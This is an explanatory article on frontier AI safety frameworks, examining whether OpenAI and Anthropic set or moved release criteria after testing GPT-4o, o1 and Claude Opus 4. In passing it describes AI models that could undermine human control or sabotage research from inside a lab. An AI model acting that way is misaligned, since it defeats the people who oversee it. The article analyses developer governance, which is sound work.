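# Frontier AI releases judged by criteria that shifted after testing, 2024–2026

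## What AI developers promise before testing, and how criteria can move afterwards

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states how dangerous a model's abilities may become before the developer must add protections or hold the model back. The policies cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a short list of extreme harms such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Developers themselves write the frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether to release a model. A framework's value to outsiders therefore depends heavily on the developer committing to a criterion before testing the model and then applying that criterion to the results. Between 2024 and 2026, outside critics accused several developers of choosing a threshold, an interpretation of the results or a required safeguard only after they knew the results. A post-hoc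 criterion is a rule, or an interpretation of a rule, that a developer sets after seeing the results it is used to judge.

### The frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started the practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. By May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed eight versions of the policy. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It replaced that version in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Google DeepMind dates the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024 and the fourth, numbered 3.1, to 17 April 2026.

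Sixteen organisations, including these three companies, agreed to a common version of the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the developer adequately reduced it. The commitments refer to "pre-defined thresholds" and require a way to assess whether a model has breached them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and the reasons. Four more companies joined later. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier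 AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

### From threat model to release decision

The frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in design. The entry on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the steps.

The work begins with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm with a model's help. OpenAI's threat model here covers non-state attackers who use an agent already known to science. OpenAI is concerned that a capable model would make such attacks more likely and more frequent. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

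OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not define "meaningful", so people can disagree considerably about whether a particular model reaches the threshold.

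OpenAI ranks this threshold as High. High abilities significantly increase an existing danger, and a model that has them needs sufficient safeguards before release. Critical abilities bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel biological agent. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had played no operational role. No OpenAI model carried the Critical label until 1 September 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

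Nobody can observe "meaningful assistance" directly, so developers rely on test scores or other measurable signs that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's automated biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The framework doesn't include these scores, so readers cannot tell from it alone which results would have caused concern. Slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts, can then check what the automated tests suggest. OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous questions, because a real attacker would look for ways around refusals. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower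 bound on what the model can do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same two layers under other names. Its main capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and a model that meets an "alert threshold" may reach one of them before the next full assessment.

Indicators become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from concerning levels of ability. For example, a developer might treat 40 correct answers on a 50-question biology test as a warning. If its last three models each got 48 or 49, every new model will set off the warning, whether or not it could help a novice build anything dangerous, and the developer can learn almost nothing from a rise from 48 to 49 about how far off the capability threshold is. A low score would still be reassuring, but the developer no longer gets low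 scores, so it has to build a harder test or rely on its staff's judgment.

OpenAI's staff compile test scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of the company's own leaders. The group then makes the determination, which is the formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The group weighs the "totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, so it does not have to call a model High just because it scored above the indicative threshold. A rule-out is a determination that the evidence shows a model to be below a threshold. A developer that can neither confirm nor rule out a crossing can instead make a precautionary designation, which means applying the safeguards without finding that the model has reached the threshold.

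Each threshold has a safeguard standard, the set of security, misuse and alignment protections that the developer must have in place once a model reaches that threshold. For the High biological threshold, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model, and protections against misuse before any outside release. The misuse protections might include training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or verifying their identity. OpenAI offers these as examples and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. For each safeguard, OpenAI staff decide how to measure its effectiveness and what level of performance is sufficient.

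Under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2024 and 2025, more capable models required stronger safeguards, which were numbered as AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models ran under ASL-2 protections until they reached certain capability thresholds, at which point Anthropic had to adopt the ASL-3 Security Standard, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard or both. The security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The deployment standard protects against dangerous use by customers. Anthropic's plans for it in October 2024 included software that screens questions and answers in real time, and rapid repair of jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions. Strictly, "ASL-3" describes the protections around a model, which a developer can put in place as a precaution, although news coverage often makes "an ASL-3 model" sound like a verdict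 on the model itself.

The release decision comes last. OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major releases. These usually appear in a system card or model card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards.

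### Six things that can move

A developer that dislikes the consequences of a test result can change the process at several points. The examples below are invented, and all involve a developer with a biological threshold like OpenAI's.

| What moves | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The threshold's wording | A trial shows that the model helps people with basic training, and the developer rewrites the threshold to cover only people with no training at all. |
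| The indicator | The warning score is 60%, the model gets 68%, and the developer raises the warning score to 75%. |
| The burden of proof | The developer had promised to show that the model was below the threshold, and releases it because nobody has shown that it is above. |
| The required safeguards | The filter was to block 99% of dangerous questions, it blocks 93%, and the developer declares 90% sufficient. |
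| Which models are covered | A new model scores alarmingly high, and the developer reclassifies it as an update to an old one, which needs no assessment. |
| When results are published | The developer had promised the safety report on launch day and publishes it six weeks later. |

A real developer would seldom need to break a written rule to make such a move, because the frameworks allow most of them. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, the company's response may include updating the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. Google may also wait until a model reaches a level to choose specific safeguards, reasoning that nobody can always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without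 comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

Developers also have some discretion over which models their frameworks cover. OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly and significantly. The advisory group decides ambiguous cases. Google reassesses a later version of a model only when it finds a material gain in ability that could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI promises to publish results but sets no deadline.

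The burden of proof is the easiest of the six to overlook because it can depend on a single verb. OpenAI's biological threshold applies to a model that "can provide" the assistance, which leaves open who has to show that it can. In Google's framework, a model reaches the level for models capable of evading oversight when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Under that wording, doubt is enough to place a model at that level. A developer whose threshold lacks such a phrase can resolve doubt in either direction after testing, and may be able to cite its own text to support either decision.

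### Why a criterion should come first

A developer that chooses a criterion after seeing the result can fit it to the result, and meeting a fitted criterion is no evidence that a model is safe. For example, a pass mark set before testing might clear 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Someone who thought a new model equally likely to be safe or dangerous could then raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to about 82% after learning that it passed (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.2). If the developer instead sees the score first and always chooses a mark the model clears, the announcement will read the same, but safe and dangerous models will all pass, so the same person should stay at 50%.

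Anyone who had seen the original criterion could easily spot outright fitting of that kind. A subtler version can happen without bad faith. Suppose an ambiguous rule has three defensible readings, one of which permits the launch. Staff who have worked on the model for a year, with a release date close, know which reading that is before they weigh the arguments. They may choose it sincerely. The pass is still weaker evidence than if they had chosen the reading without knowing the score, and an outsider cannot tell how much weaker. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the data for much the same reason.

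### Changes that need not be improper

Later changes to the criteria are not always suspect, because keeping a bad rule just to look consistent would be a poor way to manage the risk. The developers never presented their criteria as final. OpenAI called its first thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them, and the Seoul commitments expressly allow for revision.

Some changes correct errors. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI measured the effect of safeguards by rerunning its tests for dangerous abilities on the protected model. A model that has learned to refuse will score low on such tests even if a persistent user could talk it out of refusing, so it made sense for OpenAI to abandon this "flawed approach" in 2025 and test each safeguard instead. Other changes remove an ambiguity. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research after readers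 noted that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either researchers' productivity or overall progress in AI abilities, which was what Anthropic had meant.

A change can also make a rule stricter. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, a tier below its Critical ones, to catch significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Such changes don't make a model easier to release, so there is little reason to suspect that the developer fitted them to its test results.

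Some changes are harder to classify because they have a respectable reason and also suit the developer. Anthropic disclosed two in its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month interval ran out, and the new policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short interval encourages rushed ones. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for measuring autonomy, although on one reading the policy required a change to its text as well. Anthropic believed the new tasks gave a stronger assessment. It may well have been right about the quality of the tests, but the six-month interval is a looser rule that followed a missed deadline, and the autonomy tasks changed before the policy did.

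## How to check whether a criterion was set before the results

In its 2024 review, Anthropic said it had changed its autonomy tasks before it changed its policy. Developers rarely disclose the order of events like this, so outsiders usually have to work it out from old web pages, safety reports and news stories. Most accusations that a criterion was set after the results depend on that order.

### The procedure

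The check starts with the version of the framework in force when testing began, which may not be the version in force at launch, let alone the one on the developer's website today. Testing can begin earlier than it appears, because developers also test models during training. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI was to run tests before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Staff who have seen a half-trained model's scores can guess roughly how the finished model will do, so a rule they write at that point may be influenced by the likely results even though it predates the final ones. The criterion's date should therefore be compared with the date of the first results on the ability in question.

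Five events then need dates: the tests, the determination, any amendment to the framework, the launch and the publication of the safety report. Exact dates are often unavailable, but an outsider can usually find the earliest and latest day on which each event could have happened. Suppose a copy of a framework saved on 3 June has the old threshold and a copy saved on 9 June has the new one. If the developer tested the model from 15 to 20 June, and had no earlier scores for it, the amendment came first. If the developer says only that it tested "in early June", outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out that the threshold changed after testing.

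The third step is to compare the earlier and later texts line by line, including definitions and exceptions. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular kind of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring these tests. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Others praised the revision's clearer risk categories. One revision can loosen some rules and tighten others, so each change needs its own assessment.

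The comparison should show which of the six items in the table of invented examples changed, and whether the change made this model easier or harder to release. A framework can become stricter overall but easier for one model to pass, for example if the developer tightens its rules on cyberattacks and drops the one category in which the new model scored badly.

The last step is to ask whether the developer, given the same results, would have made a different release decision under the earlier text. That decision includes the release date and the safeguards around the model. If the earlier text would have blocked the release, or required safeguards that the developer did not have, the change mattered and the developer owes the public a good reason for it. If both texts allow the release, the change made no difference this time, although it may for the next model. When the earlier text is ambiguous,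 the outsider has to try each defensible reading and report which ones would have blocked the release. Sometimes the question can't be answered because the earlier text required a test that the developer never ran.

### What the sources can prove

Archived copies of a web page are the best evidence of when a text became public, but they cannot show when the developer wrote or adopted it. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024, is titled *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) and has a risk scorecard near the bottom. The scorecard is stamped "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the launch. Archived copies of the page from 13 May and 24 July have no scorecard, but a copy from 26 July has one. The stamp gives the date OpenAI says it last updated its ratings, but the public could not see the scorecard on that page until more than ten weeks after the launch.

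A developer's change log is strong evidence that a change happened, since the developer admits it, and it usually gives the official reason. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because staff may leave out an edit they consider minor or describe a looser rule as a clarification. The log therefore cannot replace the line-by-line comparison.

System cards give the results and the determination as the developer chose to report them, but they are less reliable as a record of what the developer knew on launch day. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testing by outside experts that continued until late June, more than a month after the launch. The assessments by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, also came after the release of the text version. Anyone judging the May decision has to set aside the evidence from after the launch. The date on the cover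 can also mislead, because two copies of the card dated 8 August 2024 give different scores for how often the model avoided unsafe answers to requests for forbidden content. The scores are 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio on OpenAI's web page, but 0.95 and 0.93 in the PDF. These scores had no bearing on the framework's thresholds, but the discrepancy is a good reason to save a copy of any card on the day it appears.

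Current and former staff are often the only public source on the order of events inside a company. They tend to speak anonymously, may have seen only part of the process and may have grievances. Their accounts are much stronger evidence when the company confirms the facts and disputes only the interpretation.

The biggest gap is that developers rarely publish the dates of their tests and determinations. OpenAI very probably has these dates, because its 2023 framework required the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. Proposals to change the framework had to include the new wording and the evidence for and against the change, and the company was to document its decisions internally. With those records, outsiders could quickly answer most of the questions in this procedure, but the records are not public.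 Even where the law requires developers to publish changes to their frameworks, outsiders need the test dates to know whether a change came before or after the results.

### GPT-4o: one week of testing and a report 87 days later

GPT-4o gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply the framework. The dates that an outsider can establish are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI adopts the framework that governs the release. |
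| April 2024 | Company leaders agree a fallback plan in case the final tests produce alarming results. |
| One week in spring 2024, exact dates unpublished | OpenAI runs the final tests. |
| 8 May 2024 | Date on the scorecard, which rates persuasion Medium and the other three categories Low. |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches the model for text and images. |
| 24 to 26 July 2024 | The scorecard appears on the launch page. |
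| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI publishes the system card. |

A Washington Post story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, made the April plan and the week of testing public. It was out by 12 July 2024, when the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) summarised it. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, which one of the three complained was "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Many employees were dismayed at the haste, although they expected the model to pass.

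An OpenAI representative from the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. He considered that enough time to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had done practice runs in the preceding weeks and had human testers ready in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to study the results. OpenAI's fallback plan was to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff and promised more time in future.

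The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company decided before the results how it would respond to bad ones. But the published account doesn't define a bad result. The agreed trigger was "anything alarming", so staff had to decide what counted as alarming after they had seen the scores, days before the launch.

On launch day OpenAI announced only that GPT-4o did "not score above Medium risk" in any of the four categories. It did not say which categories were Medium and which were Low, or give any test scores, until it published the system card 87 days after the launch. It took that long partly because OpenAI had promised in May that the card would be a fuller account of all the model's features, including voice, which it had held back for further safety work. But most of the tests for dangerous abilities concerned text and images, which the public could already use, and OpenAI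 could have published those results in May. It did not miss a deadline, because in its 2023 framework it had promised only a "frequently updated" scorecard. Complaints about late safety reports became more common in 2025.

Persuasion was the category rated closest to a boundary. Under OpenAI's existing definitions, Low meant roughly as persuasive as a low-quality article, and Medium meant as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person. High meant as persuasive as someone able to shift opinion across a whole country. To test GPT-4o's text, OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots produced with the model changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI material was more persuasive than the human material in three of twelve cases, but not overall.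 OpenAI concluded that text "marginally crossed into medium risk", and the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline medium.

For the voice version, OpenAI changed the method and measured shifts in hypothetical party preference among more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI rated voice Low. The framework's word for Medium is "comparable", and whether 65% meets that description depends on where the company set the cutoff.

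OpenAI wrote in the card that it had based both ratings on "pre-registered thresholds", which would mean that it chose the pass marks before seeing the scores. Outsiders can't check this because the company gave neither the thresholds nor the date on which it registered them. The text result landed on the worse side of the line, which is mildly reassuring, since a developer adjusting its pass mark would more likely have ended up at Low. But this is weak evidence because the rating had no effect on the launch. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release any model rated Medium or below once its safeguards were in place, so Low, borderline medium and Medium all led to the same decision. A persuasive effect similar to a newspaper article's is also far below High.

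The check therefore shows no change to the framework's text between December 2023 and the launch, and no sign that a different reading of the persuasion results would have stopped the release. Of the six things, only the time of publication clearly gave outsiders grounds for complaint. The late report could not change a decision the developer had already made, but critics could not examine the evidence until the model had been in public use for almost three months.

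### The full o1 model: results from an earlier version

In early December 2024, OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, together with its system card. Readers soon noticed that o1 often scored lower in the card than o1-preview, the trial version OpenAI had released earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon explained that the company had run the framework's tests on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in its development, rather than on the version it released.

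In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued that OpenAI had defeated the purpose of the card by presenting a weaker model's results under a stronger model's name, without a warning. The card was meant to show that the stronger model was safe to release. He also doubted that anyone had run the tests on o1 pro, a more powerful version. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results applied to the released models, but had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December.

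Roon said that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way" and that the checkpoint had scored badly partly because it was worse at following instructions. This addresses the worry that OpenAI had shipped a poor product, but it makes the safety question harder, because a more capable model is more likely to cross a threshold. Roon also said that OpenAI now had to write system cards very often, and that the framework's tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. Testing a weaker version can't certify that the final model is not dangerous unless the developer also has reason to believe that the final model has not gained enough capability to reach the next level.

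OpenAI later gave a general defense of testing checkpoints, which a former technical employee had called bad practice. The company said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's summary of an April 2025 Financial Times report. This is hard to reconcile with Roon's description of o1. Both could be true if a short last stage of training changed little except how well the model followed instructions, but tests with long sequences of steps are sensitive to that change.

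The December 2023 framework was still in force, and its thresholds had not changed. The relevant rule is OpenAI's promise to test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". If Roon was right about how much o1 had improved, OpenAI had good reason to test the final version again. It may have done so, but thezvi acknowledged that he could only assume this because the company had not confirmed it.

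The card's ratings were Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The release decision would have changed only if the final model had reached High in at least one category with its safeguards in place. The blogger thought it plausible that o1 deserved Medium in more categories but would have been surprised by a High. He was more concerned that the same mistake might let a future model pass when it really was High. He pointed to METR's tests, in which o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task, even though METR judged that around 70% of its failures were probably spurious, for example because it misused the tools provided. OpenAI's tests provide a lower bound on a model's capability, which can show that the model has crossed a threshold, but a developer needs an upper bound to rule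 out a crossing.

### Three different charges

Critics of these two releases made two different complaints, and neither was that OpenAI had changed its criterion. The three charges are easy to confuse because each suggests that a company compromised its safety process in order to launch. But they need different evidence, and a developer can be guilty of one and innocent of the others. A week of hurried tests against a threshold from the previous year may miss a danger, but the threshold was still set before the results. A developer can also test the right model thoroughly for months and then change the threshold after seeing the scores.

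| Charge | What a critic has to show | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed testing | The developer allowed too little time or effort to find a danger that was there. | OpenAI confirmed the single week and the "squeezed" timing but considered the week sufficient. | The critics' case rested on other grounds. |
| Testing a different version | The released model differed from the tested one in ways that could affect its rating. | The published criticism did not include this charge. | An OpenAI employee confirmed it for the framework's tests. The effect on the ratings is unknown. |
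| Changing the criterion | The developer changed a rule, or its reading of a rule, after seeing results. | No known change. OpenAI did not publish its test thresholds, so outsiders cannot exclude one. | No known change to the framework. |

A developer can answer the first charge by allowing more time for testing, as OpenAI promised to do after GPT-4o. It can answer the second by testing the final model or publishing evidence that the last stage of training made little difference. It can answer the third only by publishing the criterion, with a date, before it has the scores.

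Rushed testing can make it more likely that a criterion is set after the results, because an advisory group that receives a borderline score a few days before launch has little time to ask for another test.

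## Requirements amended eight days before launch: Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic shortened the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security has to withstand. On 22 May it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Nobody disputes the change, because Anthropic published it, whereas critics of GPT-4o and o1 never showed that OpenAI had changed a rule. The argument is over whether Anthropic needed the looser wording to comply with its own policy. Anthropic was also accused of abandoning a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, before reaching ASL-3.

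Both charges depend on the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promises to define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3. |
| 15 October 2024 | In version 2.0, Anthropic promises to set thresholds for ASL-4, and to test against them before deploying a model that passes an ASL-3 threshold. |
| After the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, exact date unknown | Anthropic decides to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model, whether or not the model turns out to need it. |
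| 31 March 2025 | In version 2.1, Anthropic adds higher thresholds and drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. |
| Date unknown | Anthropic concludes that it cannot rule out that Opus 4 needs ASL-3. |
| 14 May 2025 | In version 2.2, Anthropic narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security covers. |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic launches Opus 4 under ASL-3. |

### The employees who left the scope

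The ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees". Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that list word for word and made the change in a footnote to "internal employees".

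| | Version 2.1 (31 March) | Version 2.2 (14 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders to guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", from people without persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition | Having persistent access to those systems, or being able to request time-limited access |

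"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access, not skill. An employee with no talent for espionage is a sophisticated insider if the job lets them request access to the right machines. Taken literally, both definitions cover someone who has no access today but could request it, although Anthropic presumably counts such a person as sophisticated.

The new wording on state-compromised insiders made little practical difference, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including through "insider compromise". The important loss is protection against employees with access to the weights who steal them for money, out of conviction or under pressure from criminals. On the natural reading of "most insider risk", Anthropic had to guard against many such employees until 14 May, but after that it could meet the standard without being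 able to stop any of them.

Anthropic did not publish how many employees this covers. Its changelog referred only to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who criticised the amendment on 23 May, questioned whether the number was small. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights, and he guessed that the phrase might cover everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that outside criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. The amended requirements still cover organised cybercrime, and Anthropic could hardly be highly protected against it if a great many accounts gave access to the weights.

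Anthropic partly answered this point in its report on the new safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. These steps hinder both an employee trying to steal the weights alone and a hacker with one stolen account. Anthropic therefore still had a control against the people it had just taken out of the standard's scope, but it could now relax that control for them without falling below the standard. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, which suggests that some exceptions existed at launch.

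Anthropic justified the amendment by arguing that the dangers behind ASL-3 security do not depend much on insiders. The first danger is tied to the CBRN-3 threshold, which covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic fears that large numbers of people will get hold of an unguarded model, and it considers a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably, more likely than theft to cause this. The second is tied to the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covers models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. There the company mainly worries that the model itself will sabotage its work from the inside, which does not require theft.

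Greenblatt rejected both arguments, though he had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on amateur weapon-makers. A thief might take a model for its commercial value, he wrote, and the weights could then spread widely. A stolen model that can do a junior researcher's job could speed up AI development at a hostile or less careful organisation. He did not think that a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a great danger in itself. His best objection is that ASL-3 security has to suffice for every later model up to the next threshold, including one that falls just short of substantially helping a state weapons programme or dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic's reasons concern threats from the least capable models in that range, and they become less convincing as models approach the next threshold.

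### Whether Anthropic broke the old rule first

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had breached its policy before it changed the wording. Version 2.1 required the company to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards as soon as it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. It could not show this for Opus 4, which clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests. The upgrade was mandatory even though Anthropic called it precautionary and had not decided whether Opus 4 needed it, because the company had promised to treat any model it could not clear as having crossed the threshold. The security standard also applies to stored weights, so the duty began when Anthropic determined that it could not clear the model, which was still inside the company. Postponing the launch would not have been enough to meet it.

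Greenblatt argued that Anthropic had little reason to lower the standard a week before the launch if the security it had ready met the old one. He therefore thought it likely that its security met only the new standard, in which case Anthropic may have been out of compliance from the day of the determination until 14 May.

He acknowledged several ways in which the company could have stayed within its rules:

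- Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.
- A late security review may have found a gap, which Anthropic then covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on a last-minute review.
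- Anthropic may have made the determination after 14 May, and so at most eight days before the launch. He hoped that this was wrong, and considered it especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the rule was looser.

Under version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic could temporarily use a quicker substitute if it gave "the same level of assurance", for example by keeping the weights on an isolated network. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic had to delete the weights. It had promised only to "act promptly" in the meantime, so a gap of a few days might not have been a breach.

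Another possible innocent explanation, which Greenblatt did not list, is that Anthropic believed its controls already satisfied the vague phrase "most insider risk" but wanted a clearer test before declaring, for the first time, that it had met the standard. The policy lets the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer resolve unintended ambiguities, which Anthropic then aims to clarify in the next version. But Anthropic did not present the amendment as a clarification. It wrote that version 2.2 "excludes" both groups of insiders, and that previously only one narrower group had been "explicitly excluded".

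The timing is weaker evidence of a breach than it first appears. A company applying a standard for the first time will read it more closely than before and notice both the requirements it has failed to meet and those it considers badly written, so an amendment shortly before first use is likely in either case. But Anthropic adopted the old footnote in October 2024 and kept it when it revised the policy in March 2025, and by then it was probably already preparing for ASL-3. It could have given its reasons for the amendment in March, because they rest on a general account of who might misuse a model and how.

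The report on the new safeguards does not resolve the matter either. Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls and said 5.2% of its employees worked in security roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected the standard to require. But it measured its safeguards against version 2.2, the amended text, and meeting that version is no evidence that it had met the earlier one. Anthropic also said that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for ASL-3 and made "important suggestions" for improving it. It gave no date for that review, which could as easily have been an ordinary audit in 2024 as Greenblatt's late security review.

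### The promise to define ASL-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the other accusation on launch day, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had now released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and announced that the model did not need ASL-4, without having published a definition of ASL-4.

Lovely's charge that Anthropic had dropped the promise quietly is only partly right. The company recorded the decision on 31 March, 52 days before the launch, in the changelog at the back of the policy. Anthropic wrote there that it would no longer "maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations", meaning tests for the next level up, by the time it developed models at the current level. Its reason was that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and it said it would instead reconsider the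 whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But in its website summary of the policy's new version, which more people are likely to read, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment and left out the one it replaced. Lovely later amended his article to acknowledge that a document linked from the website discussed the change.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. This is a poor answer to the charge, because Anthropic had already explained in a footnote to the 2023 policy that a level primarily meant "a specific set of safety measures". If anything, the redefinition strengthens the case that defining ASL-4 meant describing its safeguards. Anthropic also did not mention the promise in the October changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It did announce there that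 it was giving up "prespecified evaluations" in general, and a careful reader might have inferred that this included tests for ASL-4. Yet five months later, Anthropic wrote as if the promise were only then ending.

The spokesperson also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This constrains the company's managers, but the Trust cannot veto a change, and board approval does not show that a change was unrelated to the model about to launch.

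Anthropic's better reply was that it had specified the next thresholds. It contacted Lovely after publication to say so, and an Anthropic employee called his claim false in an online discussion. The employee named two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and said the company had tested Opus 4 before release and found it below both. Lovely responded that AI R&D-4 requires only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from misaligned models. AI R&D-5 is the threshold that requires ASL-4 security. The employee conceded that the terminology was confusing but denied that Anthropic had abandoned ASL-4.

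Whether thresholds are enough depends on what the company promised, which it worded in several ways. The broadest version was to "define ASL-4". A more specific one was to define ASL-4 "evaluations" before training ASL-3 models. Elsewhere, the company promised to define both the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to those capabilities. That gives three things to check: the capabilities, the tests and the safeguards.

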